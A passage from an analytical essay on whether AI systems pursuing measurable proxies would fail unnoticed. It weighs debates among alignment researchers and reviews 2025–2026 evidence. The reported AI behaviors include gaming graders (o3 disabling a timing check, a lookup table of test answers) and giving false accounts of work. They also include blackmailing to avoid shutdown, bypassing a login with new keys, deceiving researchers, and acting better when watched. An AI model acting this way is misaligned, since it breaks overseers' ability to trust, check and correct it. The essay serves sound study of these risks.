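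Garfinkel does not call the worry irrational. Someone who can't rule out a danger may be right to prioritize it over dangers they can rule out, even if they expect it to turn out to be minor. But his argument weakens one kind of evidence, the fact that many thoughtful people are still worried years after the stories came out. That is roughly what one would see whether the risk was real or was unreal but hard to examine.

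It also helps explain why the two sides disagree about who has to prove what. Some people ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone. Garfinkel thinks this question presupposes a starting probability not far from 50 percent and demands evidence to lower it. He and others start with a low probability and need arguments to raise it. Ngo's call for exceptional evidence also reflects a low starting point. The stories do little to narrow this disagreement. If they are easy to write whether or not the catastrophe is coming, a reader at 1 percent might move to 1.2 and a reader at 50 percent to 54, both using Bayes' rule correctly. Garfinkel adds that it is unclear how to set the starting probability in a case like this, or even quite what a starting probability means. Evidence about the separate steps, such as whether people catch a failing measure in time, could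 move both readers much further.

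## Whether people would notice a failing measure and correct it

Critics dispute both the claim that AI will favor measurable goals and the claim that people will not notice when a measure fails or will be unable to correct it. The objections are related, because a system that could understand a goal without relying on a measure might also help people notice when a measure of that goal had failed.

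### Whether a capable system needs a measure

In a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann argued that the bias toward measurable goals was a limitation of machine learning at the time, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Richard Ngo developed the objection in 2021 using Christiano's own examples. Ngo argued that a law-enforcement system that hid its failures from the public would have to foresee surveys and independent studies, and distort them while people were trying to stop it. Developers couldn't teach it to do this with quick tests, because nobody can score during training whether a type of extortion will lead to an arrest months later. The system would need to reason about as broadly as a person, but people who reason that broadly can also follow a vague instruction after very few examples. Ngo asked why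 an AI flexible enough to be dangerous would still fail to learn subtle good behavior.

Christiano answered that people would still be choosing systems by their results. A capable system might know exactly what citizens mean by safety and not act on that knowledge. When the goal is measurable, developers can keep trying until the results are good, but he saw no plausible way to do this for some other goals. He told Baumann that, in a real sense, getting past the problem required solving alignment.

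This is a good answer, but it changes the first step of the argument. Measurable goals now have an advantage because developers don't know how their systems work, rather than because of any weakness of AI. That advantage would shrink if researchers learned to inspect a system's aims directly. Another commenter, John Maxwell, asked why developers couldn't try many measurements and keep whichever generalized best. They could, but they would need a further measurement to judge which one that was.

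Ngo also doubted that measurable goals win outside AI. He argued that a company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth, and that Google's search engine greatly improved people's access to information even though Google mostly tuned it using easy measures. Christiano replied that long-term earnings and survival are measurable too, and that firms do well partly because their short-term measures lead to them. That is true, but a company must wait a long time to measure its long-term earnings, and much of the later debate was about what people can do with measurements that arrive slowly.

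### Reasons to expect correction

Ngo expected unprecedented support for preventing a slow catastrophe, because it would be more harmful than anything people have faced before. He also thought an automated economy would in some ways be easier to understand than the present one, because officials could track many more quantities and analyze them with machine learning. For the story to work, people would have to know so little about the economy that they failed to notice a disaster, rather than just being confused about parts of it.

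But how strongly people respond depends on the harm they perceive, and in the measured-goals scenario they lose influence while their incomes rise. Christiano lists the appearance of prosperity among the goals the whole system is optimizing for. Ngo's argument is strong against a failure that looks like a disaster while it is happening, but much weaker when the economy seems to be booming. Christiano also worried about time, and thought it quite plausible that heavy investment in alignment would begin only five to ten years before growth became explosively fast, and that even spending a billion dollars a year in 2021 might have gone largely toward irrelevant work.

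Donald Hobson argued that people would probably notice and correct many small failures before a system learned to hide them. He imagined a city that uses an AI system to control its traffic lights and rewards it for reducing jams. The system makes people drive in circles, because moving cars don't count as jammed. If its designers forgot to penalize crashes, it might eventually learn to cause only those that someone else would be blamed for. But it would first have to cause several that were plainly its own fault, and the city would probably modify it or switch it off. In another of his examples, a system rewarded for low crime figures might make the crime report form longer. People would quickly notice, and they would have to patch the system many times before it found a method they didn't notice. Hobson therefore expected the remaining gap between such systems' goals and people's to be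 fairly minor, and the systems to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism.

Hobson's systems have to commit an offense to learn that it gets punished. A system with a detailed understanding of the world could predict that people would notice the longer form, and never try it. In a 2023 talk to other researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that when people catch a failure and penalize it, training could produce a system that no longer misbehaves, or one that misbehaves only where nobody is likely to find out. Both avoid the penalty, and he said it was very unclear which training would produce. He also thought it fairly likely that people would not see a steady progression from small offenses to large ones, because a system that expected people to step up their checks would regard the small offenses as mistakes. If so, the series of warnings might be shorter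 than Hobson suggested. But Christiano added that if these problems were real, people would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance, which supports the critics. Researchers can set traps for a system that the public would never think of setting.

Developers who test AI systems for deception would still have to interpret the results. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this difficulty to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. Investigators exposed him more than five years after his last win. If developers change their training method and then catch fewer deceptions, their systems may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would get caught. Any of these changes would probably lower the count, so a lower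 count alone is weak evidence for any of them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the 2019 essay seemed to assume human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now. He somewhat expected people to solve the measured-goals problem by default, because it would be natural to use capable AI to improve their own thinking. Carl Shulman went further, writing that people with fairly well-aligned systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and would largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulative pursuit of clicks. He therefore thought a half-failed world was unstable and would either recover or lose control almost completely.

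AI can help in this way only if people can tell good help from bad. An advisor trained on its users' ratings could learn to persuade them instead of helping them work out what is true. A reader called SoerenMind made a similar point to Shulman, that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could avoid this by checking the solutions, but if they could do that, supervising AI would be relatively easy anyway.

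*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this worry to AI systems that do alignment research. In most fields, later experiments or the behavior of real systems expose mistakes that researchers missed, but alignment lacks this safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that optimization leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that systems with shared training data may make the same ones. How many such errors would get through is an empirical question. Shah's argument works best where answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with many software bugs, whereas the measured-goals scenario concerns questions whose answers are also hard to check.

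### Training feedback and deployment feedback

Ngo and Christiano argued about correction in most detail in 2021, after Ngo distinguished training feedback, which is cheap enough to train an AI system on, from deployment feedback, which is costlier or slower and which people use to decide whether to deploy or withdraw a system. A company might train a system on millions of quick ratings, but it decides only once whether to release it and can take far more care over that decision. Another participant suggested that deployment feedback could be 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive as training feedback. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines in which thousands of people spent years studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

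Ngo thought people would have a reliable check when deciding whether to deploy a system, because they can measure many more things then than is practical during training. The system has never trained on these slower judgements, so it hasn't learned to game them, even if it has learned to game the quick ones. He argued that Goodhart's law would have little effect here, because nobody would be optimizing the slower judgements hard.

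Christiano expected a much smaller gap between quick feedback in training and slow feedback from deployment. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and train on those, or train a model to predict the slow judgements and use its predictions as quick feedback. They would also keep adjusting their training methods until the resulting systems did well on deployment feedback, since it was by definition their best estimate of what they cared about, and these adjustments would themselves be a form of optimization. He pointed out that if training already handled tasks lasting from a second to a month, it would have covered about six orders of magnitude, and extending it to two years would add only about one more. He thought the two kinds of feedback differed only in degree, whereas what people really want is a different kind of thing that they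 can't define cleanly. Good generalization from quick to slow feedback would therefore be little evidence about whether systems would also generalize to what people really want.

Ngo answered that selection over long periods is weak because it is slow. A developer who judges each system for a full year gets ten rounds of selection in a decade, while one who judges weekly gets about 520. He thought people optimize almost everything by deliberate design and by trial and error over days or weeks. If systems trained on short tasks went on to behave well for a year, it would be because their designers had found a method that scaled or the systems were deceiving everyone, as in Part II. A year-by-year search for results that looked good would have contributed little.

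To locate the disagreement, Christiano proposed a simplified case. People train a system on human evaluations made one week after it acts, decide whether to deploy it based on evaluations after one year, but actually care about evaluations after a hundred years. He thought this would be much better than the actual situation. Even so, he gave a significant probability to getting systems that worked over one year but not indefinitely, especially if people selected for good results over two years and trained on a little of the two-year data.

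Suppose the system runs a city's water supply. The table shows how three possible aims would fare.

| The system's aim | After one week | After one year | After a hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable water supply | Good | Good | Good |
| A high rating next week | Good | Bad | Bad |
| High ratings for the next few years | Good | Good | Bad |

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply and the city evaluates it after one year. If the system optimizes for a high rating next week, it puts off maintenance, pipes burst within months, and the city finds the problem at the evaluation. If it optimizes for high ratings over the next few years, it maintains the pipes but pumps out groundwater that takes decades to refill. It then passes the evaluation as easily as a system that shares the city's goals.

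Suppose that of all the systems that do well after a week, 50 percent aim for a reliable supply, as intended, 40 percent for a high rating next week, and 10 percent for high ratings over a few years. The one-year evaluation removes the 40 percent, so 83 percent of the remaining systems (50 out of 60) have the intended aim. If instead 10 percent aim for a reliable supply and 50 percent for high ratings over a few years, only 17 percent of the remaining systems have the intended aim. The evaluation removes the same 40 percent in both cases, so the city cannot tell from the results which case it is in.

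Ngo therefore needs to assume that hardly any unintended aims survive both evaluations. He argued that the more the two differ, the fewer ways a system has to do well on both while doing badly by people's real standards. Christiano needs to assume that training produces the surviving unintended aims about as readily as the intended one, but not that people are careless or their evaluations poor. In the real case he has a further reason for concern, because a system that wanted good ratings forever might deceive the evaluators to get them.

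Ngo supported his assumption by arguing that a system can observe human instructions during training, but for much of that time may have no concept of the reward that shapes it, just as humans did not evolve a concept of genetic fitness. He added that it isn't very good at fooling people during most of its training. He concluded that its motives should settle on something like doing what people say. Christiano based his assumption on the view that a natural version of following instructions is doing whatever the person who gave them would rate highly. Where following instructions conflicts with getting high ratings, the system that aims for ratings scores better in training, and he believed that models were already beginning to respond to quirks in how people evaluated them.

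Ngo and Christiano agreed that the core question was how systems generalize. Ngo became much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument, but objected that it relied heavily on an idea of natural generalization that nobody seemed to have explored in writing. Christiano accepted that the idea was critical and that his essay barely discussed it. He said he often argued that people who really tried had at least a 25 or 50 percent chance of getting systems to generalize well, and was also happy to argue that the chance was at most 50 or 75 percent. He added that people couldn't determine how systems would generalize just by comparing training methods, because both of the bad outcomes in his essay would produce good-looking behavior over long periods.

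### What happens when a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) treated one part of the dispute mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assumed that a system faithfully optimizes the measure people give it, and asked what happens if the measure is incomplete. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. The constraint *C* ≤ 0 represents limited resources. Because *C* also rises with every attribute, more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI system) a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

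Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue (A), meaningful interactions between users (B), variety (C) and the health of the community (D), and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers find A and B easiest to measure, so they use A + B as the proxy. If every floor is zero, the robot might move through these states:

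| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works at first, and both columns rise. They diverge after the second row, and the final 1 percent gain in the proxy reduces the remaining utility by more than a tenth.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that are feasible and at least that good must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute's benefits and resource use are independent of the other attributes, each extra unit brings less benefit for the resources it uses, the benefit of extra units shrinks toward zero, and every unit uses at least some fixed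 minimum of resources. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided the minimum value of a missing attribute is low enough.

The last proviso matters because people can end up better off if the floors are high, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If the recommendation service starts with 3 of everything, true utility is 12, and fully optimizing the proxy raises it to 14.14. Neth also objects that the condition excludes all cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail in those cases too.

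Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every feasible state in which it falls to the floor is worse than today. People might believe this about trust in the courts, for example, if they thought no amount of wealth could make up for losing all of it. Whenever the condition holds, the result about floors is enough to show that full optimization leaves people worse off than when they started. Neither version shows how long this takes. The paper's published NeurIPS meta-review (2020) also includes a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

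Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then allowed the person to replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy an enormous amount of something missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in score. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. They therefore assumed an efficient robot, which cuts a missing attribute only when it can use the resources to raise the proxy. The person should build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they take up. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy is also a gain in true utility. If the robot can't leave this region before the next review, the person can update the proxy each time and keep raising true utility.

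In the first row of the recommendation example's table, A and B add about seven times as much as C and D for the same resources. In the second row all four add the same amount, and after that C and D add more. Someone who reviewed the proxy in time would stop at the second row and keep the full 20.

A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even though the robot could reverse any of its moves. It matters because the robot's speed multiplied by the time between reviews has to be smaller than the size of the safe neighborhood. If a yearly review is just often enough at one speed, a robot ten times as fast needs a review about every five weeks.

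One proof supports Christiano's side by showing that a measure can work well for a while and still cause great harm if people leave it in place. Another supports the critics by showing that regular updates can prevent this harm, even though the proxy is incomplete every time. But the second proof assumes that people know which attributes matter most at each moment, including the ones they left out because they were hard to measure. As Neth says, if people could measure all of that, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy. The proof also assumes that the robot doesn't interfere with the person's attempts to change the proxy. The people in the sensor story constantly update their measures and still lose, because eventually neither assumption holds.

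### When correction works

Neth considers a less demanding rule, under which people choose the best proxy they can think of, optimize it until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know whether life is getting better or worse overall, but they don't need to measure everything that matters. The rule won't always lead to an improvement, since things might get worse straight away, but it prevents people from pursuing a bad proxy to the end. He finds it plausible for both public policy and AI. The difficulties he raises suggest three conditions for it to work.

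People have to be able to see the harm. Karnofsky gives car safety as his example of a field where they can. A test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one, and a faulty steering wheel will probably show up on a quiet road first. The longer crime report form is just as easy to spot. It helps to have a source of information that the optimization hasn't affected. Police inspectors in England and Wales had one when they checked recorded crimes against what victims had reported. People must also be able to tell what caused the harm. Neth notes that things might get worse because of a natural disaster or a hostile group while the proxy was doing some good. Growth from other sources could also hide the damage that a bad proxy was doing.

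People also have to notice the failure in time. A car defect found late usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. The city with the falling groundwater finds out after decades. Delay does more harm when people are adopting a system quickly. If use of the system doubles every year and a serious flaw takes three years to show, reliance on it will have grown eightfold by the time people discover the flaw. Ngo's academic disciplines would need years to do their work, so how much they could help depends heavily on how fast the systems they study are changing.

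Finally, somebody needs both the power and the motive to act. Neth says that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep using a proxy after it has started to fail, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off. People may lack the motive even if the faulty systems could still be replaced and competitors would not punish a firm or country that stopped to replace them. In the measured-goals scenario, the investors who could demand a change may have little motive to do so because their accounts are growing.

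## What AI systems in use show about noticing and correcting

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn it by the following Tuesday, and later published an account of what its checks had missed. This is probably the best-documented case of people noticing that an AI system had done well on a measure but badly on what that measure was meant to capture.

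### A flattering chatbot and a canceled release

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

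OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal. The company trains its models on a mix of these signals, which are proxies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, highlights the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

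Before the launch, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it sided with the trial users who liked the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of its assessment of the model, which had been trained on the same kind of data. Ngo had argued that deployment feedback would be a reliable check because systems don't train on it. Here training and deployment feedback overlapped, so the check repeated the error instead of catching it. That supports Christiano's view that the two differ only in degree, although a developer can avoid this overlap fairly easily.

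OpenAI corrected the model quickly once it was public. It watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behavior even when user trials looked good.

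Critics of the failure stories can fairly cite this case, since people noticed the problem and the fix worked. But flattery is easy to spot, and OpenAI could still go back to the old model. The update had passed every formal check. If the model had flattered users somewhat less, the only warning might have been the testers' unease, which OpenAI had already overruled.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Ray (2026) reported the company's confirmation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October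 and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a valuable product over the results of alignment tests, at least for a time. It is weaker evidence that the tests work, because a model that deceived its testers would have gone on sale and the failure would have gone unreported.

### How often AI systems cheat

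Researchers can estimate how much gets past the checks by giving AI systems tasks they can cheat on. They call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a good score without doing what the user wanted.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported its tests of OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. o3 wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the function that would have measured the real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

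That result is relevant to the dispute about whether a capable system needs a measure at all. Baumann and Ngo had suggested that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. On this task o3 apparently did understand, and cheated anyway. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

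How often o3 cheated depended on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of software tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea of exploiting the program and made that easier to do.

More recent measurements vary just as much. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted optional shortcuts, reports rates from 20.8 to 76.1 percent, and a cautionary instruction lowered them by only about 6 percentage points. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports results for four models on two older tests. All four cheated in at least 78 percent of the impossible tasks on one test, but none cheated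 in more than 2 percent on the other. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single cheating rate for AI systems, or to infer a trend from results on different tests.

Roth and colleagues also designed a test that bears directly on whether people can correct the behavior. For each of 89 programming tasks, they put a folder with the solution and the grading tests where the agent (an AI system that works through a task using software tools) could find it. Monitoring software recorded any access to the files, so nobody had to judge whether cheating had occurred. Five agents attempted each task under five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent used the planted files.

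| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that a leak may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

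The first column probably overstates the problem, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. The second column is the most realistic, because a developer can always ask an agent not to cheat but seldom knows in advance which shortcut it will find. For four of the five models, that general request cut the rate of cheating by roughly half. Naming the shortcut nearly ended the cheating. Correction works the same way early in the sensor story, where people can stop almost any trick once they know about it.

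Whether people will know about a problem depends partly on how much work the system produces. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a simple text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features as a real user would, and used the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking.

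Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests. On programs of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. On programs of over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test answers.

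Zhao and colleagues probably count too much as reward hacking, since an agent's honest mistakes can also produce a program that fails when its features are combined. Either way, the visible score stops being informative to the developer just as the program becomes too long for anyone to read. This is the closest these measurements come to the third step of the argument, in which people fail to detect that a proxy no longer matches its goal. However, stronger models had smaller gaps, so the problem shrank as capability grew, at least on this test.

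### Corrections that fix the test

Once developers have found a bad behavior, they can train against it, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a clear example of how this can go wrong. In its tests, earlier Claude models facing fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious remedy of training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well.

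The model's rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also had the assistant explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. But the model behaved no better than before on separate automated audits that used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

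This result is a measured example of the difficulty that Karnofsky illustrated with Lance Armstrong. Anyone who had only the test would have concluded that the problem was 95 percent solved. Kutasov and colleagues could tell that it wasn't because they had a second source of information that the training had not touched, and they used it to find a better method. They trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved the audit results. The experiment supports both sides, since it shows that training against a measure can ruin it and that people who keep an independent measure can notice this and change their method.

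Something similar happened during the training of a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes practice tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. The model could make progress only by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys to get around the screen, and the training rewarded it for doing so. Staff reading transcripts noticed this fairly early. The faulty tasks were a small fraction of the training, but when staff tested the model on tasks without the flaw, it tried to guess a password every time, and in about 20 percent of runs it attempted something worse. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

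A cheat can also spread from one AI system to another, even after somebody catches it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that only a cheat could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

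Vaid then put an AI reviewer in charge of the labels. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record, or 34 percent, cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid writes in his summary that rejection offers "little protection", but his later description of it as partial seems fairer. The 34 percent rate is far below 94 percent, though still far above the 6 percent of team members who cheated when the record was empty and they had no information about how acceptance worked.

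One likely reason is that the record of a rejected cheat still contains the cheat, so an agent that has failed the faulty test can read how another agent passed it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. He also found that stating the proxy was enough to make many agents pursue it and break the rule. When he told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and showed them no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated.

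Other results in the same work are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. With one cheater in a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. The tendency to cheat carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but it largely disappeared when a new agent took over from written notes. Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model and planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments therefore show that rejecting a cheat may fail to contain it, but they don't measure how often this happens in companies that use such teams.

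### Systems that recognize a test

All of these measurements assume that a system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) checked this in November 2026 by adding one line to a task with a tempting shortcut. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rates were 34 and 7 percent. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

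The results from peralice's run of Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks may be more important. The model hardly ever seemed to cheat. The automatic graders flagged a few runs, and peralice, who was looking for cheating, almost dismissed these flags as grader mistakes because the model's account of its work seemed reasonable. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right, because the numbers in that account didn't match the ones in the model's code.

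Anthropic looks for signs of this problem inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found more generally that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

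A model that behaves better when it is told it is being tested resembles the systems in the sensor story, which avoid only what people will catch. But these findings also show that, so far, people can distinguish this from good behavior. The experiment revealed the difference with one extra sentence, and somebody discovered the false account by reading the code.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

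Chatbots and coding agents are recent, and their faults have tended to surface within days or weeks. Social media feeds have relied on proxies for much longer. They first show the posts that an algorithm predicts a user will click on, like or reply to, although the user might choose differently if asked.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 800 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Each user rated the posts at the top of their feed and the posts that chronological order would have put there. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility toward another group, compared with 52 and 38 percent in chronological order. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but they did not prefer its political ones. When the researchers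 ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility declined, although users might then have seen more of what they already agreed with. Nobody used the new ranking, so the study can't show how it would affect people over months or years.

Experiments that changed people's feeds have found fairly small effects. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts further down X users' feeds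 during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, the participants' feelings toward the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. If engagement ranking seriously harms society, the harm is too slow or too diffuse for experiments of this length to detect much of it.

Facebook did sometimes correct its measures. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on internal documents, describes one case. From 2017 Facebook's algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Some employees soon worried that this would favor provocative posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation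 and were as active as before.

Facebook took about three years to make a fix that had almost no downside for the company, even though its own staff had suspected the problem early on. OpenAI corrected its flattering chatbot in five days. The difference probably has less to do with the companies than with how visible the harm was. Users could notice the flattery in a single conversation, but no one scrolling through a feed could see how the angry-face reaction was affecting it. Facebook's fix also changed only one weight, and the company went on ranking posts by predicted engagement.

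These cases make it hard to believe that people will simply overlook bad measures, or that noticing one is enough to fix it. They don't show what would happen in the later part of the stories, where the harm builds up slowly and the people who might correct it have lost much of their control. In every case from 2025 and 2026, the developer could still withdraw the model, change the training or rewrite the test. Somebody could also still read the transcript or the code and understand what had gone wrong, an ability that people in the sensor story lose shortly before the end. Fable 5.2's false account of its own work suggests that models can make this somewhat harder.

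## The objection from the economics of principals and agents

People have always delegated work to others they couldn't fully monitor, and on the whole they have gained by it. Soon after Christiano's 2019 essay appeared, the economist Robin Hanson used this experience to argue against it in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He thought Christiano was predicting a kind of failure that economists had studied for decades, and that nothing they had learned suggested it could become catastrophic.

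### Hanson's argument

He starts from the premise that AI systems are agents. In economics, an agent is someone paid to help another person, the principal. Somebody also has to pay for an AI system that uses real resources, so the same theory should apply. The agent may earn an agency rent, an extra gain it makes at the principal's expense because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. There may also be an agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what they wanted even if the agent gains nothing extra.

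Hanson then argues that these losses normally grow in proportion to the activity, so if people do twice as much through agents and get about twice the value, they probably lose about twice as much too. A firm whose agents produce 100 and waste 10 keeps 90. If better agents produce 200 and waste 20, it keeps 180. The firm would be worse off only if the waste rose above 110, from 10 percent of output to more than 55 percent. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting that losses will grow by more than gains across the whole world, with disastrous results.

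Economists have found many conditions that make agents harder to manage. Hanson lists hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, fear of risk, and agents who are hard to replace or who can easily coordinate, but he doesn't list intelligence. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever, yet the principals' losses in these models are modest.

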